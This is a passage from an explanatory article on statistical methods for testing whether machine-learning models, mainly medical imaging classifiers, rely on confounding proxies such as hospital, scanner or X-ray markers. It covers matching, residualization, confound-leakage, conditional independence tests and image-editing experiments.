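They also stratified by other biomarkers. Colorectal tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, often also have a BRAF mutation, and a model predicting either one did substantially worse among tumours with the same status for the other. This matters for treatment because MSI predicts a good response to certain immunotherapies, while the usual BRAF mutation is treated with drugs that block its effects.

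Because of this, and because the models improve only modestly on grade alone, Dawood and colleagues advise against using them in place of molecular tests. They still suggest using the models to decide whom to test first, provided that a laboratory test confirms the result. They also suggest using them on old or scarce tissue samples that can't be tested further, to select samples for expensive tests in drug studies, and to generate hypotheses.

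### Balancing the training data instead

A tester can also balance the training data and train a new model, as researchers did when they balanced data by sex for a model of binge drinking. If the new model does well on a matched test set, the data must contain signal beyond the proxy, which is the first claim. This result doesn't show whether the old model used that signal. It may not have, because the proxy was easier to learn.

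In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built five training sets of chest X-rays that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. They trained a model on each set and tested it on new patients from the same hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

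| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of the five models, the balanced one scores lowest on data from its own hospitals and highest on data from Indiana. Someone choosing among the five by internal score would pick the model that scored lowest in Indiana.

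In *SpurBreast*, a dataset of breast MRI scans, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) took all the training images with tumours from scanners of one magnetic field strength and all those without tumours from scanners of another. A standard network reached 99% accuracy on validation data with the same pattern and 52% on the test set. Flipping the images of one class upside down had the same effect. When they tied the label to ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery instead, test accuracy was between 69% and 77%, not far below the 77–82% of models trained on random samples. A perfect correlation in the training data therefore doesn't always make a network rely entirely on the proxy, because that also depends on how easily the network can read the proxy from the image.

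Each patient in the *SpurBreast* test set supplies slices both with and without a tumour, so field strength, age and all other patient traits, recorded or not, are roughly balanced between the classes. This design is worth copying, but it only works when the target varies within a patient.

### Keeping hospitals apart

When the proxy is the hospital, matching can be hard because many hospitals contribute only a few patients. The usual alternative is to split the data so that no hospital appears in both the training and test sets.

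Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) did this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, with TCGA slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. A network could identify which hospital had submitted a slide with an average AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. The AUC was still above 0.85 after the researchers standardised the stain colours.

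In ordinary three-fold cross-validation, researchers split the patients into three parts, train on two, test on the third and rotate. Slides from one hospital usually end up in all three parts, so a model can learn how common a mutation is at each hospital and use that in testing. Howard and colleagues put each hospital entirely in one part. Assigning hospitals at random would often give the parts very different shares of positive cases, so they used quadratic programming, an optimisation method, to make the shares as equal as possible.

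Across 58 targets, the AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 targets that models could predict with ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable. For breast cancer patients' genetic ancestry, which varies a lot between hospitals, the AUC dropped from 0.798 to 0.507. The AUC changed little for features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as grade and the main breast cancer subtypes.

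The split was noticeably uneven for 7 of the 58 targets, all in colorectal cancer, where one part held more than three quarters of the patients with a known MSI status. The split would also remove a real association that exists at only one hospital. It doesn't remove a proxy that works the same way at every hospital, or prevent a model from treating a new hospital like a training hospital that uses the same stain.

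Data from outside the original collection can break the proxy's link with the target or preserve it. Zech and colleagues also trained a model on the natural mix of patients from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays were positive for pneumonia, and NIH, where 1.2% were. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. AUC is based on pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without. The combined figure can exceed the other two because in about 73% of its pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

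In Indiana, the same model had an AUC of 0.815, well below 0.931 but slightly above its AUC within either training hospital. The drop came mostly from losing the advantage of comparing patients across hospitals, so the within-hospital AUCs would have been a good warning even without external data.

A chest drain, however, accompanies a treated pneumothorax at almost any hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that models that rely on common medical practices, such as using drains or portable scanners, may score well on external test sets and still be of little use to doctors. External scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to proxies, such as different labelling rules or milder cases.

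### What matching does to the sample

If the portable machine had scanned only diseased patients, there would be no healthy patients from that machine to match with them. The tester would have to leave out the portable scans and limit the claim to the fixed scanner. The same problem is harder to see with continuous variables. Chyzhyk and colleagues check for it by building several test sets with different random seeds and measuring how many people the sets share. Sets that each hold a fifth of the data would have an overlap of 0.20 by chance, and theirs had an overlap of 0.36 for the intelligence scores. An overlap near 1 would mean that the method could find only one test set.

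Small groups are a more common problem. With 20 diseased and 20 healthy patients in a stratum, a measured AUC of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.68, so the model could be useless or fairly good. Dawood and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance for each stratum, not just for the whole study.

Dropping patients can also bias the result upwards. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) describes attempts to predict people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Balancing the data by discarding people made the accuracy higher than it should have been, and simulations showed why: the procedure tended to remove those who were hard to classify. (Its preferred alternative is regression, which discards nobody but has problems of its own.)

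More often the bias goes the other way, since matching makes the healthy patients resemble the diseased ones. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns of this where the matching variable is a mediator, as tumour grade may be. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, found that matched studies underestimated how well a marker predicts by itself but overestimated what it adds to known risk factors by a factor of 2 to 10. The same happens in the hospital example, where the lesion detector adds 0.050 to the scanner rule's AUC in the full data but 0.125 in the matched set. The matched figure is good evidence that the model has some other source of information, but it overstates how much the model would help at the hospital. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction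 models* recommends weighting the matched patients so that they represent the full population.

### When "no significant drop" means something

Researchers often want to claim that a model gains little or nothing from the proxy, which is a stronger claim than that it relies on more than the proxy. They support this by reporting that the drop in performance on a matched or external test set was not statistically significant, but a small enough test set will give that result for almost any model.

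Zech and colleagues trained a model only on Mount Sinai data, and its AUC was 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.756 in Indiana. They call these comparable because the difference wasn't significant (P = 0.273). But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the published intervals imply a 95% interval for the drop of about −0.04 to 0.13. The model's AUC fell by 0.085 at NIH, a drop they count as significant, and the Indiana data can't rule out a loss of that size.

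An *equivalence test* assumes that a change is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing the results, the researchers fix a margin, the largest change they would consider unimportant, such as 0.05. They then compute a 90% interval for the drop and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If only a loss matters, they need to check only that the upper end of the interval is below 0.05. They must fix the margin first because anyone who has seen the interval could choose a margin just wide enough to pass.

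If the largest acceptable drop in AUC is 0.05, the Mount Sinai model fails in Indiana because the 90% interval for its drop reaches about 0.12. The model trained on balanced data also fails, despite AUCs of 0.739 and 0.732 and a P value of 0.88, because its interval reaches 0.08. Gale's hip fracture model would pass easily, since its two AUC intervals, 0.99 to 1.0 and 0.98 to 1.0, allow a drop of only about 0.02. If the Mount Sinai model's AUC truly did not drop in Indiana, the test would need roughly 180 pneumonia cases there, instead of 39, for the model to have an 80% chance of passing.

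## Adjusting for the proxy statistically

Unlike matching, which breaks the proxy's link with the target by leaving patients out, regression can keep every patient. The tester estimates how much of a quantity the proxy predicts, subtracts that part (*residualization*), and checks whether the remainder (the *residual*) is still associated with the target. But the result depends on the regression having the right shape. Regression also produces a result even where there are no comparable patients. For example, if everyone over 80 in the data is diseased, a regression on age extends the line it fitted to younger people.

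### Three things to adjust

Let z be the proxy, y the target and x_j one of the input features, such as the volume of a brain region. To adjust the input, the tester regresses each feature on the proxy and keeps the residual:

x_j = a_j + b_j z + error

clean x_j = x_j − (â_j + b̂_j z)

The hats mark estimates. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* describes the aim as making the data look as if everyone had the same value of the proxy, for example as if every person in a brain study were male. Chyzhyk and colleagues point out that a polynomial or a random forest can replace the straight line, but that a regression that is too flexible also fits chance patterns and may remove signal unrelated to the proxy. The tester then trains a new model on the clean features. If the new model predicts the target, that is evidence of signal beyond the proxy, unless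 one of the faults described below explains the result. As with balanced training data, the result doesn't show what the old model used.

To adjust the target, the tester computes the residual y − (â + b̂ z) and trains a model to predict it from the original features. *Integrating across neuroimaging modalities boosts prediction accuracy of cognitive ability* adjusted for the volume inside the skull, which affects brain measurements and is closely related to cognitive performance. *Prediction of cognitive performance differences in older age from multimodal neuroimaging data* adjusted for this volume as well as age, sex and education, and compared the results with models that used only the last three variables.

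In the hospital example, 80% of patients on the portable scanner are diseased, so a diseased patient there has a residual of 0.2 and a healthy one −0.8. On the fixed scanner, the residuals are about 0.91 and −0.09. The residuals average zero on each scanner, so a model that only detects the scanner can't predict them. But a linear regression can miss a curved relationship. In the earlier example where the youngest and oldest patients had the highest risk, it would remove almost none of age's effect, so a model that estimates age could still predict the residuals.

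The third option is to adjust the finished predictions, as Richard Dinga and colleagues proposed in 2020. The model stays as it is, so the result bears on the second of the four claims, that the model's score predicts the target beyond the proxy. Let s be the model's score on held-out patients. The tester fits two regressions:

y = a + b z + error, which explains a share R²(z) of the variance in y

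y = a + b z + c s + error, which explains R²(z, s)

*Incremental R²* is R²(z, s) − R²(z), the share of the target's total variance that the score explains beyond what the proxy explains. *Partial R²* is incremental R² divided by 1 − R²(z), the share of variance that the proxy leaves unexplained. It measures how much of that remaining variance the score explains. The *partial correlation* is the square root of partial R², with the sign of c.

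The hospital model adds a lesion detector to the scanner rule. With disease coded as 1 or 0, the scanner alone explains 51.0% of the variance, and the scanner and the model's output together explain 63.5%. Incremental R² is therefore 0.125, partial R² is 0.125 / 0.490 = 0.255, and the partial correlation is 0.50. A report should state which of these figures it gives, because they can differ widely. If a proxy explains 98% of the variance and the model's output adds one percentage point, partial R² is 50%.

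The tester can get the same incremental R² by regressing the score on the proxy and squaring the correlation between the residuals and the target. This method is convenient when there are many proxies, since one regression can remove them all from the score.

### Fitting inside the training folds

If researchers estimate the regression on the whole dataset, the cleaned training features depend partly on the test patients, so the test is no longer independent. The correct procedure is to repeat the adjustment in every cross-validation fold. In each fold, researchers estimate â_j and b̂_j on the training patients, use those estimates to clean both the training and the test features, train the model, and score it on the test patients.

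Chyzhyk and colleagues compared cleaning all the data jointly with fitting the regression on the training data alone, and found that joint cleaning can mislead in either direction. In simulated data with a real link between brain and target, joint cleaning removed the signal completely, while fitting on the training data alone preserved it. With real brain scans, joint cleaning hardly changed the prediction of fluid intelligence, giving an average error of 4.08 points, compared with 4.10 without any adjustment for age. Fitting the regression on the training data alone raised the error to 5.59, which was not significantly better than the 6.04 they got with shuffled labels (P = 0.23).

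Adjusting the predictions needs less care because the scores already come from held-out patients and the regression has few coefficients. But incremental R² can't be negative when you fit and evaluate the regressions on the same patients, so even a useless score will seem to add something. Shuffling the scores many times and recomputing incremental R² shows how much to expect from chance.

### Confound-leakage

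Residualization can also put the proxy *into* the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) show this in *Confound-leakage* with data on bank customers, where the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. A small decision tree reached an AUC of 0.75 on the original features. They then residualized the features on the target itself, an extreme case of a proxy. A successful adjustment should have removed nearly all of the features' ability to predict the target, but a new tree reached 0.98, even though the residualized features were nearly identical to the originals (median correlation 0.99). They had fitted the regressions on training data only, so fitting inside the folds doesn't prevent this problem.

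A yes-or-no feature makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose calcium deposits show up in 153 of the hospital's 300 portable scans (51%) and in 343 of its 700 fixed scans (49%), and that they have nothing to do with the disease. Regressing the feature on the scanner type amounts to subtracting each scanner's average, which leaves four values:

| | Deposit | No deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 | 0 − 0.51 = −0.51 |
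| Fixed scanner | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 |

A decision tree that splits at −0.50, 0 and 0.50 can now identify the scanner for every patient. It can therefore apply the rule "portable means diseased" and get an AUC of 0.857 from a feature that was useless before the adjustment. A linear model can't do this, because the adjusted feature averages zero on both scanners. If deposits were equally common on both scanners, the subtraction would leave the same two values on each, and the feature wouldn't reveal the scanner.

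Hamdan and colleagues found the same in simulations. With a perfectly balanced binary feature, the AUC after adjustment was 0.50. When they swapped two of the feature's values within each fold, the AUC rose to 1.00. In a heart disease dataset, a decision tree with two binary features shrank from 117 nodes to 5 after adjustment, while its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.99. Rounded numbers, such as age in whole years, can also leak this way. Continuous features can leak if their distributions are skewed or two-peaked, since the subtraction may move one group's values into a gap in the other's.

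Subtracting the target improved decision trees on eight of ten standard datasets, and random forests and small neural networks on seven. When Hamdan and colleagues simulated weaker proxies, whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, they saw possible leakage in five of the ten datasets.

One clinical example is a model that detects attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech, with 6,016 features from only 126 people. Before adjustment, a random forest had an AUC of 0.71. Adjusting the features for age, sex, education and depression raised it to 0.86, and adjusting for depression alone raised it to 0.91. The forest was probably recovering depression scores, which had a 0.61 correlation with the diagnosis, from the adjusted features, so the increase may not reflect a clearer speech signal of ADHD.

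One check for leakage is to shuffle each feature across patients before residualizing, which destroys any real signal. If a model trained on the shuffled and then adjusted features still beats chance, the adjustment must have leaked information. In the bank data, shuffled features gave an AUC of 0.48 without adjustment and 0.99 with it (0.52 and 0.98 in the 2022 version of *Confound-leakage*). In the ADHD data, they gave an AUC of 0.84 after adjustment for depression.

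The other check, which the 2022 version calls more direct, trains a model on the part that the regression *removed*, â_j + b̂_j z. If adjustment helps only by removing noise, this part should predict the target no better than the original features do. In the bank data, it had an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the original features. But with a single proxy, every removed part is the proxy multiplied by a constant and shifted, so this check amounts to a proxy-only baseline. It shows that the proxy could account for the gain, but the shuffled features are better evidence that it did.

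Shuffling can miss leakage that depends on how a feature is distributed within each group. In one simulation, adjusting for the proxy raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42, although the feature was linked to the target only through the proxy. The rise did not appear when the feature was shuffled across everyone, but it did when the feature was shuffled only among people with the same proxy value. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule leakage out.

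Residualizing the finished score can leak too, if the tester then computes an AUC. The hospital model gives every portable scan a score of 1, so those patients all have a residual of 0. On the fixed scanner, the 30 patients with a detected lesion have a residual of 0.957 and everyone else has −0.043. The residuals have no correlation with the scanner, but they still rank every portable-scanner patient above most fixed-scanner patients. The AUC of the adjusted score is 0.911, slightly higher than the original 0.907, even though the AUCs within each scanner are 0.5 (portable) and 0.75 (fixed), as the last section showed. Incremental R² doesn't have this problem here, because it depends on correlations, not ranks.

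An improvement after adjustment is therefore a reason to examine the result more closely. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted people's income from demographic and mental health data and adjusted for educational qualifications. The average error fell from 0.79 to 0.77, but on test sets where income and qualifications were unrelated, the predictions were no better than chance. The researchers suggest the adjustment may have added information about qualifications.

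### A noisy measurement of the proxy

Suppose a model's score correlates at 0.8 with the patient's true value of some proxy, the target correlates at 0.6 with that same value, and the score and target are otherwise unconnected. The correlation between score and target is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, all of it due to the proxy. Adjusting for the proxy's true value would reduce this correlation to zero.

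But the tester has only a measurement of the proxy, with a *reliability* of 0.7, which means that 70% of the measurement's variance comes from the true value and the rest is random error. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, give a formula from 1965 by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for what happens next. If k is the reliability, r(s,y) the correlation of score and target, and R(s) and R(y) their correlations with the true proxy, the partial correlation is

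[r(s,y) − k R(s) R(y)] / √[(1 − k R(s)²)(1 − k R(y)²)]

= (0.48 − 0.7 × 0.48) / √[(1 − 0.7 × 0.64)(1 − 0.7 × 0.36)]

= 0.144 / 0.643 = 0.22.

The whole partial correlation is spurious, even though it makes the score seem to predict the target beyond the proxy. With about 155 patients, the tester would have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. The misfiled scans in the hospital's log were an example of the same problem with a yes-or-no proxy.

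*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced the correlation only to 0.33, while controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a significant spurious correlation 92% of the time.

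A larger sample makes false positives more likely, since it gives the test more power to detect the leftover correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 people, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, a test that should have a false positive rate of 5% has a rate of 76%. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate is still 25%.

They also found that false alarms were most common at middling reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this to the assumption that the predictor and the control variable are equally noisy. If the predictor has no error, as with a model's recorded score, the spurious partial correlation falls steadily as the control variable becomes more reliable. A better measurement of the proxy therefore always helps, even a slightly better one. In the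 example above, the partial correlation is 0.32 at a reliability of 0.5, 0.22 at 0.7 and 0.09 at 0.9.

If nobody knows the reliability, the tester can calculate how high it would have to be for the claim to survive. Sorjonen and colleagues derive this from the observed correlations of the score and the target with the measured proxy, r(s,m) and r(y,m), and from L, the lower end of the interval for the score's standardized coefficient after adjustment:

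required reliability = r(s,m) r(y,m) / [L (1 − r(s,m)²) + r(s,m) r(y,m)]

With 400 patients in the example, the coefficient would be about 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.37. Given the observed correlations of 0.67 and 0.50, the measurement would need a reliability of about 0.80. Its reliability is only 0.7, so the result doesn't support the claim. The formula handles only one proxy at a time, which Sorjonen and colleagues admit limits its practical use.

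### Conditional independence tests

Partial correlation can also give wrong answers when the relationships are curved or the distributions lopsided, as they often are with the output of machine-learning models. A *conditional independence test* checks more generally whether two variables still carry information about each other once a third is known. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters have proved that no such test can both control false alarms and detect real effects for every possible distribution, so any usable test has to make assumptions about the data.

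Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, describes two tests that make no assumptions about how the model's predictions are distributed. They have opposite null hypotheses, so it is easy to mix them up:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a small P value means |
|---|---|---|
| Full confounder test | Given the proxy, predictions and target are independent | The predictions carry information about the target beyond the proxy |
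| Partial confounder test | Given the target, predictions and proxy are independent | The predictions carry information about the proxy beyond what the target explains |

The full test addresses the second of the four claims, so a developer hopes for a small P value. The developer hopes for a large P value on the partial test, which checks for bias from the proxy. If the target correlates with the proxy, an accurate model's predictions should also correlate with it to some extent, and the partial test allows for this.

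The partial test works by shuffling the proxy while preserving its relationship with the target. First, a regression estimates the probability q of each proxy value given the target. The procedure then picks random pairs of patients and decides whether to swap their proxy values. For patients i and j with proxy values z and targets y, the odds of a swap are the product of two ratios, one for each patient:

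[q(z_j | y_i) / q(z_i | y_i)] × [q(z_i | y_j) / q(z_j | y_j)]

In the hospital, 80% of diseased patients and 8.6% of healthy ones had the portable scanner. The odds that a diseased patient with a portable scan swaps scanner labels with a healthy patient with a fixed scan are (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.086 / 0.914), or about 0.02. Two diseased patients swap half the time. After many rounds, the shuffled labels are still as strongly associated with disease as the real ones, but have no further link to the model's predictions. The tester makes 1,000 such copies and, without retraining the model, computes the R² between its predictions and each copy. The P value is the share of copies whose R² is at least as high as that of the real labels.

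In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, the test detected a proxy at least 94% of the time when the proxy contributed only about 4% of the variance in the predictions. With 100 people, the proxy had to contribute about 12% for the test to detect it 75–98% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed near 5% except with extremely skewed data.

Spisak applied the test to models that predict fluid intelligence from brain connectivity in the Human Connectome Project. Predictions from the unadjusted features were biased by age group and scan period (both P < 0.0001). The full confounder test, which appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (2021), also gave P < 0.0001 for every model. Both tests were needed to show that the unadjusted models used the proxies and also carried information beyond them.

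After Spisak residualized the features on the scanning period, the partial test gave P = 1.0, meaning that practically every shuffled copy of the scanning period had a stronger relationship with the predictions than the real one did. This is suspiciously good, because intelligence scores varied slightly with the period (R² = 0.032) and accurate predictions should have too. The adjustment had probably removed too much. Even so, R² for intelligence rose from 0.095 to 0.114. The model was linear, so the kind of leakage that decision trees exploit is unlikely to explain the increase, and the adjustment may have removed noise.

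Correcting for a proxy doesn't always remove its influence. In 866 people from a collection of autism studies, the imaging centre biased the unadjusted model's predictions, and it still did (P = 0.009) after Spisak applied ComBat, a widely used method for removing differences between batches of data.

These tests examine a finished model. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (Simnacher, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead tests whether an image carries any information about the target beyond a set of known confounders, which is the first of the four claims. An image has too many pixels for ordinary tests, so a neural network, trained either unsupervised or on another task, first reduces it to a short vector. A conditional independence test then checks whether this vector is still associated with the target given the confounders. One such test checks whether adding the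 vector to the confounders improves predictions of the target. Another swaps the targets of patients with similar confounders and measures how much of the association disappears.

Simnacher and colleagues applied their tests to brain scans and personality traits in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and confirmed the null results of several smaller studies. However, the network may have discarded the relevant detail when it compressed the image, which could also produce a null result. A positive result could still come from proxies that were unlisted or badly measured.

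### Removing too much

If the real signal and the proxy overlap, subtracting the proxy also removes some of the signal. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted age from the brain scans of 9,302 people in the UK Biobank and adjusted for head motion, because older people move more in the scanner. Without adjustment, the average error was 4.82 years. With residualized features it was 8.23, worse than the 7.12 they got with shuffled labels. Yet on test sets where age and motion were unrelated, the error was only 5.08, against 7.26 with shuffled labels. The scans did contain information about age besides motion, but someone who had only residualized would have concluded that they didn't.

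Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, calculates the loss for cases where the target influences the features, as when a disease changes a scan. Residualization leaves only a fraction 1 − r² of the covariance that the target's influence produces between a feature and the target, where r is the correlation between target and proxy. With the correlation of −0.67 between intelligence and age in the earlier example, 55% of that covariance would remain. The loss occurs because the regression on the proxy alone attributes some of the target's effects to the proxy.

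Chaibub Neto's alternative, *causality-aware adjustment*, includes the target in the regression but subtracts only the proxy's term:

x_j = a_j z + b_j y + error

clean x_j = x_j − â_j z

The tester estimates both coefficients on the training set and subtracts â_j z from the training and test features, without needing the test patients' targets. In large samples, this keeps the target's full effect on each feature. Chaibub Neto proves that the remaining covariance is never smaller than with residualization, and that predictions are at least as accurate in some special cases. The argument is for linear models. With a yes-or-no feature, subtracting â_j z can still create the four values that a decision tree exploits.

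Over-adjustment makes some results easier to interpret. If a model still predicts well after the tester has credited the proxy with all the predictive information it shares with the model, the remainder can serve as a lower bound on the model's other information. This bound fails if the tester measured the proxies poorly, left any out or allowed leakage, because each of these mistakes makes the remainder too large.

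Evaluators of language models adjust for length in a similar way. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which one language model judges which of two answers is better, and its judge tended to prefer longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the judge's choice from the models being compared, the difference in length and the instruction. They recalculated each model's win rate with the length term set to zero, to estimate how often it would win if both answers were equally long.

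Spangher, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) extend this to dozens of proxies in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They trained language models to predict human preferences, such as which stories on a Reddit writing forum get the most upvotes, and searched for variables that predict votes without reflecting quality, such as the time of posting. Where a spurious feature affected more than 60% of the data, they split the data by it. They deleted simple surface features from the text and subtracted from each model's score the part that the remaining variables predicted.

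As the number of variables rose from 0 to 70, the AUC for story upvotes fell from 0.79 to 0.74, and the curve levelled off towards 0.73. Spangher and colleagues treat the adjusted result as a lower bound. It is still above 0.668, their estimated limit for a model that sees only scores on quality criteria that people can put into words. However, they report AUCs for residualized scores, which can retain some of the proxy, as the hospital example shows.

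They also note that controlling for a variable changes what the model predicts. A model adjusted for length predicts which of two equally long stories readers would choose. If readers like longer stories partly because they have more room for the plot, length is a mediator, and the adjustment removes something readers value.

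## Removing or changing the proxy in the input

Matching and regression compare a model's scores across patients, so they can only show what the scores correlate with. The tester can find out what the scores depend on, the third of the four claims, by changing an image and running the same model on it again.

When the proxy sits in one place, like a label in the corner of an X-ray, two edits are easy to make. The tester can hide the label and see whether the model still performs well, or hide everything else and see whether the label alone is enough. These sound like two ways of asking the same question, but they aren't. Suppose half the patients in a test set are diseased. All of the diseased patients have a visible lesion and a "portable" label on the X-ray, and none of the healthy ones have either. Four models could all score 100% on the original images:

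| The model answers "diseased" if it detects | Accuracy with the label hidden | Accuracy with only the label visible |
|---|---|---|
| the label | 50% | 100% |
| the lesion | 100% | 50% |
| either one | 100% | 100% |
| both together | 50% | 50% |

The third model passes both tests because the two cues are redundant, so it can use whichever one is left. Someone who only hid the label would conclude that this model ignores it, but the model would classify every healthy patient with a portable label as diseased. The fourth model drops to chance without the label even though it never predicts "diseased" without a lesion, so a drop to chance after hiding the proxy doesn't refute the third claim. Testing that claim on the fourth model requires keeping the label and painting out the lesion.

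Hiding a region also doesn't remove a proxy that is spread over the whole image. A scanner's noise pattern is in every pixel, and models can still predict a patient's race from heavily filtered X-rays.

### Moving the letters on a COVID-19 X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained such a model on the same kind of data. The 408 positive X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the sources, such as how a hospital labels its films, therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

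This rules out matching and regression, since neither source has both positive and negative images to compare. In a news article from the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the researchers worked, Joseph Janizek likewise says that techniques for reducing such associations don't work when the association is perfect.

The model did very well on new images from its own two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. If performance means the distance of the AUC from 0.5, a nearly perfect score would have dropped to about 0.75. A second model, trained on the Spanish data, also did well on its own sources and badly on the first model's data. The Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region, but from different collections and periods.

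A drop like this can have causes other than reliance on a proxy, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models showed the same drop. Another possible cause is that patients whose X-rays end up in scientific papers may have more visible disease than a typical patient with a positive laboratory test, so the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop remained.

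Saliency maps, which are meant to show which pixels matter to a prediction, had highlighted the laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that label the patient's left or right side. These markers looked different in the positive and negative sources. The researchers then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image and measured the change in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's predicted probability of COVID-19.

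| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0.001 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million | 0.005 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 0.005 |

The third edit tested another difference between the sources, since the shoulders tended to be higher up in the positive images.

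These numbers need a control, because pasting anything into an X-ray creates hard edges and puts tissue where it doesn't belong, which alone might disturb the model. So for each edit the researchers also made 1,000 random ones. For the markers, they swapped random patches of the same size, and for the shoulders, they pasted random patches into the same corners. The P values use the same formula as Braun's, with random edits in place of shuffled labels. The first is 1/1,001, so none of the random patches lowered the score as much as the marker did. The other two are each 5/1,001, so in each case four random patches raised the score more than the real edit did.

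The control shows that the effect isn't just due to pasting. It's less clear that the marker's *style* is responsible, because most random patches contain smooth tissue and no bright letters. Swapping markers between two negative images would test this, since it puts new letters in the image without adding anything typical of COVID-19. A large change in odds may not change the diagnosis, since odds of one in a billion, multiplied by a million, are still one in a thousand.

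DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance comes from signs of the disease. Half of that performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest may come from proxies that work everywhere. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the external images too. The conclusion seems plausible, but the edits show only that the markers and shoulders affect the output, not how much of the AUC each one accounts for.

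### Hiding the lungs and the optic disc

PadChest, the source of the negative Spanish images, also contains labels for many other conditions. *Mask of Truth* used 93,203 PadChest X-rays to test how well models detect five conditions with the lungs hidden. It compared five versions of the data: full images, images without the lungs, images with only the lungs, and two more that replaced the exact outline of the lungs with a rectangle. It trained models on each version and tested them on all five.

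The rectangle matters because a black mask that follows the lungs exactly still shows their size and shape, which some diseases change. The exact outline also leaves out things a doctor would want to see, such as an effusion (fluid that collects around the lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

Models trained and tested on the same kind of image did well on every version. For effusion, their AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Even the models trained and tested without the inside of the rectangle had AUCs of at least 0.74 on every condition, and their lowest was for pneumonia. A baseline that used the patient's sex, the patient's year of birth and the direction of the beam had AUCs of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the area around the lungs must also contain other information.

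These models show what information is in the data, but not what the full-image model uses. To test that, the researchers ran the full-image model on the masked images without retraining it. For all five conditions, it did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs, where it was near or below chance for some conditions, including pneumonia. When the researchers gradually enlarged the visible area, the score came close to that on full images only once a wide margin around the lungs was included.

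Some of that margin is medically relevant. To see how much, the researchers gave masked images to a radiology resident with five years of experience. The images without the lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. So the models used either signs that a radiologist doesn't use or proxies. Proxies are more likely, but one reader and 35 cases aren't enough to be sure.

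The same researchers then studied glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The training and test images came from Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs taken with three cameras.

| Part of the photograph used in training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
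| Only the disc, in a rectangle | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

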